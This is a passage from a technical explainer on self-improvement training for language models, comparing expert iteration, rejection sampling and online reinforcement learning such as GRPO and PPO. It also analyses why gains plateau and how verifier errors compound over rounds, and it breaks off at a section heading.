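These results suggest that the source of the mistakes in the training data explains much of the difference between success and failure. The most direct evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues' experiments on code, where paired fine-tuning taught the model to repair another model's programs, but the skill did not carry over to its own errors. On a fixed set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, paired fine-tuning raised the repair rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost equal to SCoRe's 60.6%. When the models had to correct their own programs on HumanEval, paired fine-tuning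 lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3% between attempts, while SCoRe raised it from 52.4% to 64.6%.

Wu and Raghunathan found a similar difference when training the verifier. Fine-tuning it to copy feedback written by the informed copy did not improve it. Training worked when the verifier wrote the feedback itself and the informed copy supplied only the probabilities. They attribute the first method's failure to off-policy data, since a verifier that has only copied good feedback has no practice continuing from its own weaker sentences.

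Refreshing the data is not enough if the objective allows the model to stop correcting, as it did in the collapse under ordinary online learning. Training on first attempts alone does not teach the skill either. After standard RLVR, Wu and Raghunathan's generator gained more from fresh independent attempts than from revisions, and training in the revision loop reversed this.

The frozen verifier in that loop may eventually cause the same problem as stored corrections, because it learned from an earlier generator's mistakes, and those mistakes change as the generator trains. Wu and Raghunathan propose retraining the verifier and generator in turn, but their experiments cover only one cycle.

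## How does the loop compare with online reinforcement learning, and who uses it now?

Expert iteration samples a large batch of answers, filters it, and fine-tunes the model on what remains for many steps before sampling again. Online reinforcement learning samples again after each small update, so its training data always come from a recent version of the model. Several developers now use both, training one model online, collecting its accepted answers, and fine-tuning another model on them.

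### What online training adds

Besides fresh samples, online methods usually have a baseline, which lets them learn from rejected answers as well as accepted ones.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer by subtracting its group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model.

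If 2 of 10 answers to the pencil problem are right, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right answer scores 2 and each wrong one scores −0.5. Like filtering, GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every answer is wrong, which happens 85% of the time with 16 samples and a pass rate of 1%.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method, takes its baseline from a second network trained to predict the reward. That network is usually about as large as the generator, so PPO needs a lot of memory.

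*DeepSeekMath* reports a small experiment on the effect of fresh samples alone. The researchers compared two ways of training a 1.3-billion-parameter model: ordinary RFT, which drew all its samples from the starting model, and an online version, which drew them from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early in training, when the model still resembled its starting point, but the online version was clearly ahead later.

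GRPO did better than online RFT, but the two used different verifiers. A trained reward model scored GRPO's answers, while a rule compared online RFT's final answers with the answer key. GRPO's advantage could therefore come as much from the graded scores as from training on failed answers. GRPO did better still when the reward model scored each step instead of the whole answer. This suggests that step-level feedback can add useful information to an outcome check, even when a model provides that feedback instead of people.

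### Expert iteration against PPO

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared expert iteration with PPO on Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their expert iteration sampled 96 solutions per problem, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and fine-tuned the base model afresh each round until accuracy stopped rising. PPO sampled four solutions per problem and updated the model continually. Both methods checked the final answer in the same way.

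Some runs began with a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions, and others with a model that had only two worked examples in its prompt. SVAMP is another set of grade-school word problems. Each cell gives the 7B model's accuracy, then the 13B model's.

| Starting model and test set | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human solutions, GSM8K | 41% / 48% | 48% / 53% | 44% / 51% |
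| Prompted only, GSM8K | 5% / 3% | 31% / 40% | 32% / 41% |
| Prompted only, SVAMP | 6% / 5% | 58% / 69% | 44% / 51% |

Expert iteration beat PPO clearly on SVAMP, and by a few points on GSM8K after supervised training. Without that training, the two were level on GSM8K. In the runs that began with supervised training, PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 solutions, while expert iteration needed roughly ten times as many. Both methods still took about a day, because PPO's memory use slowed its sampling. When Havrilla and colleagues cut expert iteration to four solutions per problem on GSM8K, starting from the prompted model, it needed no more samples than PPO and lost only a few points of accuracy.

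When PPO also received extra reward for steps that matched the reference solution, accuracy fell slightly, to 43% and 50%, probably because the model learned to copy that solution. The extra reward was a crude substitute for process supervision, since it gave nothing for valid steps that weren't in the reference solution.

Havrilla and colleagues attribute the near tie to a lack of exploration. Neither method strayed far from solutions that the pretrained model could already write, so PPO's more elaborate updates had few new solutions to learn from. They also note that these tasks are deterministic, and imitating successes is known to work well in such settings. I would not extend the result to current models without further evidence, because Llama-2 could write only short solutions and the problems were easy.

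### What the failures contribute

In a later study, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the filtered method also used fresh samples, so the main difference between it and online reinforcement learning was whether failed answers were used in training. Xiong, Yao and colleagues trained two models on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, they drew 1,024 problems and, for RAFT and GRPO, sampled four answers to each. Their version of RAFT, the filtered method, trained the current model on accepted answers only and then sampled again.

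They also tested RAFT++, which uses two techniques from PPO. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer, and it stops raising the token's probability once that ratio passes a limit. Their version of REINFORCE had no baseline and gave right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1. The table shows average accuracy over three mathematics tests.

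| Method | Trains on rejected answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE without uniform groups | Yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the LLaMA model. On LLaMA, plain REINFORCE did worse than either filtered method, so training on failed answers as well can hurt performance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a wrong final answer is too coarse a reason to make a whole solution less likely, because many of its steps may be good.

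The last row shows REINFORCE trained without the problems whose four answers are all right or all wrong. Removing these problems alone raised REINFORCE by 2.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on LLaMA, which accounts for all of GRPO's lead over it. On LLaMA, Xiong and colleagues also removed each kind separately. Removing the all-wrong problems improved training reward the most, while removing the all-right ones helped little. They report these results only as training curves, without exact percentages.

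They think the likely cause is that updates from all-wrong groups are noisy and misleading, and can dominate training. Such groups are common, since a problem with a 20% pass rate produces one 41% of the time. GRPO gives them a weight of zero and expert iteration never trains on them, so both avoid the harm. But one ablation fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives all-wrong groups a weight of zero, yet that change alone did not improve the reward. Something else about how the variants weight their data may also matter.

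Many online methods now deliberately drop such groups, so they also use a filter, but on problems instead of answers. For example, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and requires every group to contain at least one right and one wrong answer.

The remaining failures, which come from problems the model sometimes solves, seem to help mainly by preserving variety. Xiong and colleagues found that *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster at first but slowed noticeably after about 100 iterations, and GRPO eventually overtook it. A likely reason is that raising the probability of only the sampled right answers takes probability away from all other answers, including right ones the model did not happen to sample, while lowering the probability of a wrong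 answer leaves more for them.

The loss of entropy also depends on the training settings. When Xiong and colleagues raised the limit on how far RAFT++ could increase token probabilities, the LLaMA model's entropy stabilized and its accuracy later in training improved, although it still trained on no rejected answers.

### The rejection-sampling stage of DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI combined the two approaches. The researchers first applied GRPO directly to a base model, rewarding correct final answers and the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

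R1 itself went through four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, made largely from R1-Zero's correct answers.
2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on problems that a program can check, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. Rejection sampling from the stage 2 model, followed by fine-tuning.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, which also used reward models for helpfulness and safety.

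In stage 3, the stage 2 model wrote several answers to each reasoning problem, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. They checked some answers with rules and others by having the DeepSeek-V3 model compare them with a reference answer. They also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 examples remained, mostly mathematics and programming. The researchers added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. The paper does not give the number of answers per problem or the share that passed, so we can't tell how selective the filtering was.

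| Benchmark | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Stage 3 left scores on mathematics and competitive programming almost unchanged. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a 4-point gain there amounts to little more than one problem. The large gain was in code editing, and the researchers attribute it to the general and software-engineering data they mixed in. Here, the filtered examples seem to have preserved reasoning while the model learned other things.

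The stage was also cheap. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1.

People still worked on this pipeline, though they did not label the steps of the 600,000 solutions. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model imitated their versions, and people then checked the results.

### Later pipelines

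According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the R1 recipe. Several reports from 2026 describe a similar stage and give their own figures.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for agents that act in the physical world. Its developers used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage wrote four solutions to each query, and about a million examples passed both the answer check used in reinforcement learning and further filters. The developers trained the original pretrained model on these examples, then started the second stage from the resulting model. They consider reinforcement learning good at improving reasoning, but think that using it to extend reasoning to a very large set of queries takes too many resources.

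Other developers use the filter to combine specialist models into one. *MintAct* (2026), which describes an agent that operates phones, computers and websites, first used reinforcement learning to train a separate model in each of four domains. Each specialist then attempted tasks from its own domain, and a vision-language model judged which attempts had succeeded, leaving about 37,800 mobile, 21,000 desktop, 7,000 web and 24,000 visual-tool attempts. *MintAct* reports that a single model trained on these for one epoch, with equal weight on each domain, improved in all four. Specialists attempted most tasks only once, but the visual-tool tasks needed four passes to yield enough successes.

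*OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on a recommendation model, also pools accepted outputs from specialists trained with GRPO. According to the report, GRPO concentrates a model on a few high-confidence items and tends to make it forget useful behaviour between updates. Rare successes can be lost this way, but storing them as fine-tuning data lets the model train on them again.

Training specialist models and merging them into one has become common. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Omni as examples. The merging isn't always done through filtered text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing the previous version's mixed reinforcement-learning stage with *on-policy distillation*, in which the merged model writes the answers and learns to match a specialist's next-token probabilities. *Solar Open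 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists. It doesn't cover the composition of its supervised data, so outsiders can't tell whether the data include filtered model outputs.

### When the offline loop is the better choice

Stability is one reason to prefer the offline loop. Havrilla and colleagues could run expert iteration with the same settings as ordinary fine-tuning. Their PPO runs collapsed after about a hundred updates without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With PPO, they also had to stop the reward-predicting network from interfering with the generator, and to lower the sampling temperature when they started from a prompted model.

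Slow verification also favours the offline loop, which can collect attempts for days without keeping a training run waiting. The DeepSeek-R1 researchers did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long. They proposed two remedies, rejection sampling and running evaluations asynchronously alongside training. Solar Open 2, a model of about 250 billion parameters, was trained with fully asynchronous reinforcement learning, so slow tasks are now a weaker argument for the offline loop than they were in 2025.

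Special

ists can be merged by training a final model on their stored text, which has the advantage of not requiring access to their environments or reward functions. On-policy distillation is a direct competitor for this use because it trains the final model on its own outputs. I found no published comparison of the two methods at equal compute.

The offline loop is a worse choice when the aim is to keep improving at a task that a program can check quickly. In the DeepSeekMath experiment, training on stored samples became less effective than training on fresh ones once the model had changed substantially. Self-correction suffered similarly when the stored mistakes no longer matched the model's own. Havrilla and colleagues add that PPO did better than methods like expert iteration in earlier work on human preferences, where a learned model supplies the reward. They suspect that PPO's limits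 on how much the model can change also limit how much it exploits the reward model's errors. Expert iteration has no explicit limit of this kind, although restarting from the base model each round may provide some of the same protection.

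## Why do the gains level off?

Most runs of expert iteration improve quickly and then slow down. *B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier methods stopped improving after three to five rounds, and ReST-EM's curves flattened even sooner. Researchers have proposed four causes. All four can affect the same run, but each produces different signs and needs a different remedy.

| Proposed cause | What it should look like | What should restart progress |
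|---|---|---|
| Unsolved problems give no signal | The same training problems stay unsolved round after round | Problems of intermediate difficulty |
| The model overfits a fixed problem set | Accuracy rises on training problems but not on new ones | More problems of the same kind |
| The generator catches up with its verifier | Accepted answers are no more accurate than rejected ones | A better verifier |
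| Sampling explores less | Answers grow alike, and pass@k falls at large k | More varied sampling, or a fresh start |

### Problems that stay unsolved

The model learns mainly from problems it solves only some of the time. As it improves, it comes to solve these reliably, so its progress can stop if the problem set has a gap in difficulty between them and the problems it still can't solve.

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, tested this in theorem proving. Their model wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid proofs, so a weak verifier can't explain a plateau here. They generated 5,600 inequalities to prove, 800 at each of seven levels of difficulty, and gave the model proofs of only 100 others, all easy. They compared retraining the model after each round of proof search with continuing to search using the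 same model.

The loop with retraining proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level, while the loop without retraining proved none. The gain is small, but it shows that training on easier problems can help a model solve a harder one when more sampling alone does not.

The researchers then wrote 327 competition-style exercises in Lean, without proofs, to bridge the gap between Lean's library of general theorems and miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. After training on the library theorems alone, the prover solved 27.2% of the miniF2F test problems in one attempt and 35.2% within 64 attempts. With the exercises and inequalities added, it solved 29.6% and 36.6%. But it proved only 100 of the 327 exercises, and Polu and colleagues suspect that the set was too sparse for the model to progress from one level of difficulty to the next.

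Their results also show that a flattening curve need not be approaching a ceiling. On held-out library theorems, the pass rate rose from 56.3% to 62.6% over eight rounds of training, and the gains followed a logarithmic curve, with about 2 points added each time the number of rounds doubled. Such a curve flattens every round but has no limit below 100%, and three or four rounds are too few to distinguish it from a true plateau.

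### Overfitting a fixed problem set

ReST-EM's second round on APPS is the clearest case of overfitting, because accuracy rose on the training problems and fell on new ones. By contrast, the share of training theorems that Polu and colleagues' prover could prove rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, and its pass rate on held-out theorems also rose.

Polu and colleagues had about 25,000 training theorems, more than ten times the number of APPS problems used for ReST-EM. This fits the idea that a larger problem set delays overfitting, but the two experiments also differ in model, task and training data. For instance, Polu and colleagues kept only one copy of each proof step across all rounds and found this important for keeping training stable. When Singh and colleagues varied only the number of MATH problems, the differences in results were small enough to be due to chance. Overfitting can stop a loop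 from improving, but these experiments don't show how often it is the main cause of a plateau.

### The generation-verification gap

Where no answer key exists, the generator often serves as its own verifier. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a generator could learn from such a verifier. If J is average accuracy, the *generation-verification gap* between a generator f and a verifier g is

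gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

In their example, a model writes five answers to a question about babysitting pay, and three are right, so its accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts two right answers and one wrong one, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 points. The model's accuracy would rise by the same amount if it learned to reproduce the accepted answers exactly.

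The gap can vanish for different reasons. Suppose that the generator solves a problem with probability a, and that the verifier accepts right answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability e. Then

gap = a(1 − a)(s − e) / [as + (1 − a)e]

This gap is zero if the generator is always right, if it is always wrong, or if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often (s = e). Only the last case fits the idea that the generator has caught up with its verifier. A zero gap averaged over many problems could equally mean that the model always solves some of them and never solves the rest, which is the first cause in the table.

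With a perfect answer key, s is 1 and e is 0, so the gap is 1 − a on every problem the model can solve at all. It closes only when the model solves those problems every time. The third cause therefore explains the flattening of ReST-EM poorly, and it fits loops in which a model grades itself much better.

### How the gap varies with model size

A model that is 99% accurate can have a gap of at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also compute a *relative gap*, which divides the gap on each problem by the room for improvement, 1 − a, and averages the results. In the table, Qwen-2 models grade their own GSM8K answers from 1 to 10 after writing out some reasoning, and the filter keeps answers that score 8 or more.

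| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The absolute gap shows no steady trend, but the relative gap grows with model size. Song and colleagues report that the relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute when the grading method is stable. In their Qwen-1.5 results, however, the 7B model has a smaller relative gap (5.5%) than the 4B model (6.9%). The trend was also unreliable in instruction-tuned models.

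Using different models to generate and grade answers separates the effects of the two roles. When the 72B model graded the 0.5B model's answers, the gap was 21.6 points. When the 0.5B model graded the 72B model's answers, the gap was −3.1 points, meaning that filtering made the accepted set worse. The gap grows with the size of the verifier and shrinks with the size of the generator, presumably because a strong generator's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

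The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions from Natural Questions, every Qwen-2 model had a gap below one point, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72B model solved only 8.8% unaided but had a gap of 17 points. The smaller models had almost no gap, apparently because they couldn't check a sudoku solution, even though doing so is easy in principle.

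### How the gap closes over rounds

Song and colleagues then ran the full loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote out its reasoning and marked its own answers right or wrong. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. On MATH, this took up to four rounds. When the 7B model graded answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without writing out reasoning, the gap was nearly gone after one round.

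Even the early gain came partly from formatting rather than better reasoning. After the first round, the 7B and 14B models were more accurate than their original accuracy plus the gap. Song and colleagues traced the surplus to the models learning to write answers in the form the scoring program required.

Replacing the verifier after the loop has stalled would test this cause more directly. Wu and Raghunathan came close to this with their trained verifier, but most of the gain in their stalled generator's first attempts came from practice at revising.

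### A model of the ceiling

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) turns the same idea into equations that predict where a loop will stop improving. The equations take their form from physics, where a difference in potential energy drives a change and shrinks as the change proceeds.

The measure is uncertainty, the average of −log p(y | x), so lower values are better. *Solver uncertainty*, U_s, is the uncertainty of an ordinary sampled answer. *Verifier uncertainty*, U_v, is the uncertainty of an answer the model has selected from several. To select one, the model scores each answer, discards those with low scores, and takes the remaining answer with the highest probability per token. Fine-tuning then trains the model on the selected answers.

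The gap is G = U_s − U_v, and both uncertainties fall at rates that depend on it:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)
dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time, and k and b describe how strongly the gap drives improvement. The solver improves faster than the verifier (α > β), so the gap shrinks and progress slows. If G₀ is the initial gap, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ − b/k) e^(−k(α − β)t) + b/k

and the solver's uncertainty ends at

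U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − [α / (α − β)] (G₀ − b/k)

Suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 50 and the verifier's at 40, b is zero, and α is three times β. The solver's uncertainty falls by 15 and the verifier's by 5, so both stop at 35. If the verifier did not improve at all, the solver would stop at 40. The ceiling therefore depends on the initial gap and on how much the verifier improves along with the solver. As β approaches α, the predicted gain grows without limit, which no real model could achieve.

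In the reported fits for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, exponential curves matched ten epochs of uncertainty data on GSM8K and MATH with an R² (the share of variation a curve accounts for) above 0.9. This is weaker support than it looks, because many curves that flatten out would fit ten smooth points about as well. Perhaps one of these is the logarithmic curve from theorem proving, which, unlike the exponential curves, has no ceiling. The selection rule also favours answers with low uncertainty, so a gap between solver and verifier would appear even if the model's scores were worthless.

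The equations describe uncertainty, not accuracy. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K, but it was measured on the training problems. The loop never gave the model the correct answers, so the model can't have memorized them. Better formatting could still account for part of the gain, as it did in Song and colleagues' work.

If the verifier limits how much a model can improve, outside help should raise that limit. Sun, Liang and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Compared with training without outside help, this raised MATH scores by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, it raised Phi-4-mini's score by 0.1 points and lowered Llama's by 0.8. DeepSeek-V3 scored 91% on those GSM8K problems, barely above the 89% that both small models reached alone, so its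 answers could add little. The theory also predicts that the timing of the outside answers hardly matters. For Phi-4-mini, the best and worst schedules differed by less than a point, but for Llama on MATH they differed by 2.2 points, and using the outside answers early worked best.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains improvement without any outside information as *sharpening*, which means shifting probability towards the answers that the model itself rates most highly. The rating, or self-reward, might be the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. If highly rated answers also tend to be right, the model has a kind of hidden knowledge. It rates good answers highly but rarely produces them, because finding the highest-rated of all possible answers takes too much computation. Fine-tuning does part of this search once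 and stores the result in the weights.

Suppose the model answers the pencil problem with 43, the right answer, half of the time, 53 three times in ten, and 60 the rest of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 is a simple form of sharpening. It raises the share of 43 from 50% to 66%, and doing it again raises it to 87%. If 53 had been the model's most common answer at the start, the same operation would have made that wrong answer more common.

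This explains both the early gains and the plateau. Once nearly all the probability is on the top-rated answers, training has almost no probability left to shift to them, and the model is only as accurate as those answers. Training with an answer key, by contrast, can make a right answer more likely even if the model rates it poorly, as long as the model produces it at least once.

Sharpening helps only if the model's ratings track quality, and they don't always. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested a loop with no check on correctness. They used OLMo-2, a family of open models with published training data. In each round the model wrote a billion tokens of general text, either with no prompt or continuing from a short extract of its original training data, then trained on that text.

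After three rounds, the 7B model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the length of the extract, and the 13B model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. In a control run, training on a billion tokens from a real training corpus raised the 7B model's score to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3, so the training procedure did not cause the decline.

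This is roughly what the theory of filtering predicts. If the verifier accepts every answer, a model that fit its own answers perfectly would not change, and any error in the fit can only add noise.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried filtering by *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. Keeping the third with the lowest perplexity, a crude form of sharpening, gave a score of 59.8 after one round. The middle third gave 59.9 and the highest third 59.5, and none of the three beat the original model. For general text, the model's confidence was evidently a poor guide to what was worth training on.

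They conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on outside intelligence that people build into the pipeline. Their experiments fit this view but don't test it directly, because none of the pipelines tested worked. The results also don't support a simple explanation based on the diversity of the generated text, which had no consistent relationship with benchmark scores.

### When sampling explores less

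Zeng and colleagues tracked two quantities while a loop ran. *Exploration* is the model's ability to produce right and varied answers when it samples many times. They measured it with pass@k and with a stricter version that requires several different right answers. *Exploitation* is the filter's ability to pick out the good answers. They measured it by checking whether the filter's top-ranked answers were all correct.

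Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on MATH for nine rounds, drawing 32 solutions per problem in each round. When they filtered solutions only by checking the final answer, the solutions became much less varied, and the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct rose at first and then fell. Adding a process reward model, which scores each step and was trained without human step labels, preserved much more variety. The researchers suggest that an answer check lets one common line of reasoning dominate, while step scores spread the selection across several good ones.

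The filter kept getting better at ranking solutions on MATH even as the gains slowed. In this run, at least, shrinking exploration explains the plateau better than a failing filter does.

B-STaR, their remedy, adjusts the settings before each round. For each problem, let n be the number of answers selected, n′ the number of different right answers among them, and n* the number of right answers wanted. The *balance score* is

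min(n′/n*, 1) × n′/n

The first factor rises with the number of right answers selected until it reaches 1 at n*, and the second is the fraction of selected answers that are right. If n* is 8, selecting two answers, both right, gives 2/8 × 1 = 0.25. Selecting all 64 samples when 16 are right also gives 1 × 16/64 = 0.25. Selecting ten answers, eight of them right, gives 1 × 8/10 = 0.8.

The method computes this score on 600 training problems for different sampling temperatures and filter thresholds, then uses the best combination for the whole round. On the mathematics run, it used a temperature of 0.5 in the first round and mostly 1.1 from the fifth round on, while the threshold became slightly more lenient. A weak model needs a low temperature to get enough answers right, but once trained it needs more randomness to produce anything new.

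| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K, pass@1 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.6% | 17.0% | 60.8% |
| Online RFT, answer check only | 44.0% | 23.0% | 57.2% |
| Online RFT with process reward model | 46.8% | 23.2% | 62.6% |
| B-STaR | 53.8% | 27.8% | 67.2% |

Adjusting only the temperature gave 53.1% on GSM8K and 25.0% on MATH, while adjusting only the threshold gave 49.1% and 24.6%. No fixed combination that Zeng and colleagues tried did as well as varying both during training, which supports the idea that the best settings shift as the model learns. The advantage was smaller with a stronger model. On Llama-3.1-8B, B-STaR beat their version of ReST-EM by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH. The balance score also levelled off, rising only from 0.673 to 0.679 over the last three rounds, so the method may have only delayed the plateau.

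The drop in pass@32 under an answer check conflicts with a result from Song and colleagues. They ran their loop on GSM8K with the answer key as the verifier, and pass@k did not fall even at large k. It fell only with imperfect verifiers, including a 72B model, and they attribute this to the generator settling on wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Song and colleagues ran three rounds on easy problems, while Zeng and colleagues ran nine on harder ones, so an answer key may preserve variety only for a while.

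### Restarting a stalled prover

BFS-Prover-V2, a theorem prover from ByteDance, stopped improving during training, then started improving again. In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 3 million problems that a program had translated into Lean, running around 10 million proof searches per round. They attribute its plateaus to the prover becoming very good at certain kinds of proof and no longer finding others.

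When performance stalls, they carry out what they call a soft reset:

1. The current prover solves every past problem again, and often finds shorter and more direct proofs than before.
2. A filter discards most of the proof steps, both those that the model finds obvious and those that it finds very surprising.
3. A fresh copy of a general pretrained model trains on the remaining steps alone, and this model continues the loop.

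The filter does almost the opposite of sharpening. The proof checker has already established that the steps are valid, so the model's confidence is needed only to select the steps worth learning. Very predictable steps teach the model nothing, and Xin and colleagues found that very surprising ones were often needlessly complicated.

After each reset, the score on miniF2F dropped briefly and then climbed past its previous best. The later part of the curve also includes a switch to a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, so the resets don't account for the whole rise. But the early recoveries happened without a better verifier or, as Xin and colleagues describe the reset, any new problems. Lost exploration is therefore the most plausible cause of the plateaus, although a reset would also help if the model had overfit to old proofs.

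The reset changes both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the recovery which change mattered more. Fresh weights alone are probably not enough, because ReST-EM and the prover of Polu and colleagues restart from a base model in every round and their gains still slowed. The new data, which has shorter proofs and leaves out the obvious steps, may therefore account for much of the recovery.

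Polu and colleagues got their prover improving again by writing new problem statements by hand, and Xin and colleagues did it with the statements they already had. Neither group had to label proof steps. Both relied on a proof checker, which stays just as reliable as the generator improves. A model that grades its own answers has no such checker, and in the experiments of Song and colleagues its judgement stopped being useful after two to four rounds.

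## What happens to the verifier's mistakes over successive rounds?

A verifier that accepts some wrong answers can still improve a generator, as long as it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. Whether the improvement continues depends on the kind of mistake. If the verifier's errors are random, each round removes most of the wrong answers that passed the previous round, but if they are systematic, a wrong answer that passes once will keep passing.

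### The update with a faulty verifier

As in the formula for the generation-verification gap, a is the generator's accuracy, and s and e are the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If fine-tuning reproduces the accepted answers exactly, the new share of right answers is

a′ = as / [as + (1 − a)e]

The new share of wrong answers, 1 − a′, is (1 − a)e over the same denominator. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of a right answer:

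a′ / (1 − a′) = [a / (1 − a)] × (s / e)

Each round multiplies the odds that an answer is right by s/e, where s is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and e is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 285 of the 300 right ones and 70 of the 700 wrong ones. Of the 355 accepted answers, 285 (80.3%) are right.

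Because only the ratio matters, a strict verifier can be better than a lenient one. A verifier that accepted only half of the right answers but just 1% of the wrong ones would raise accuracy from 30% to 95.5% in one round, though the round would need more samples because more right answers would be rejected. If there are no false positives, false negatives only increase the number of samples needed, provided that the verifier accepts some right answers to each problem.

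### Errors that repeat

The result of the second round depends on how the verifier judges the 19.7% of answers that are still wrong. If its errors are independent of those it made in the first round, it again accepts only a tenth of the wrong answers, and accuracy rises to 97.5%. If it always gives the same answer the same verdict, it accepts every answer the generator now writes, and accuracy stays the same.

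| Verifier errors | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drawn afresh | 30% | 80.3% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Same verdict on the same answer every time | 30% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Same wrong answers always pass, false negatives drawn afresh | 30% | 80.3% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

In the last row, the verifier keeps losing 5% of the right answers but none of the remaining wrong ones, so accuracy slowly falls.

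Answer keys and unit tests usually behave as in the second row, because a program gives the same verdict each time it checks the same answer. A language model used as a judge gives partly random verdicts, but it can also consistently favor certain kinds of answer.

### How an error spreads between problems

This calculation treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose the tests for many programming problems never try an empty list. Programs that crash on an empty list will pass, and training on them may make the model handle empty lists less often, even in problems where it used to do so. If the tests for those problems also omit empty lists, the false-positive rate rises while the pass rate stays the same or even improves.

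Hard problems make this worse. If the generator is right only 1% of the time, the verifier in the example accepts about 10 right answers and 99 wrong ones out of 1,000, so 91% of the accepted answers are wrong. On a problem the generator never solves, every accepted answer is wrong, so the verifier adds only wrong solutions to the training set, where a perfect verifier would add none.

Giving hard problems more weight helps the model learn from rare successes, but it also gives more weight to wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose the model has a 30% success rate on half of the problems and a 1% success rate on the other half. If the program keeps every accepted answer, 64% of the training examples are right. If it keeps only one per problem, which gives the hard problems more weight, 45% are right.

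### Random errors in online training

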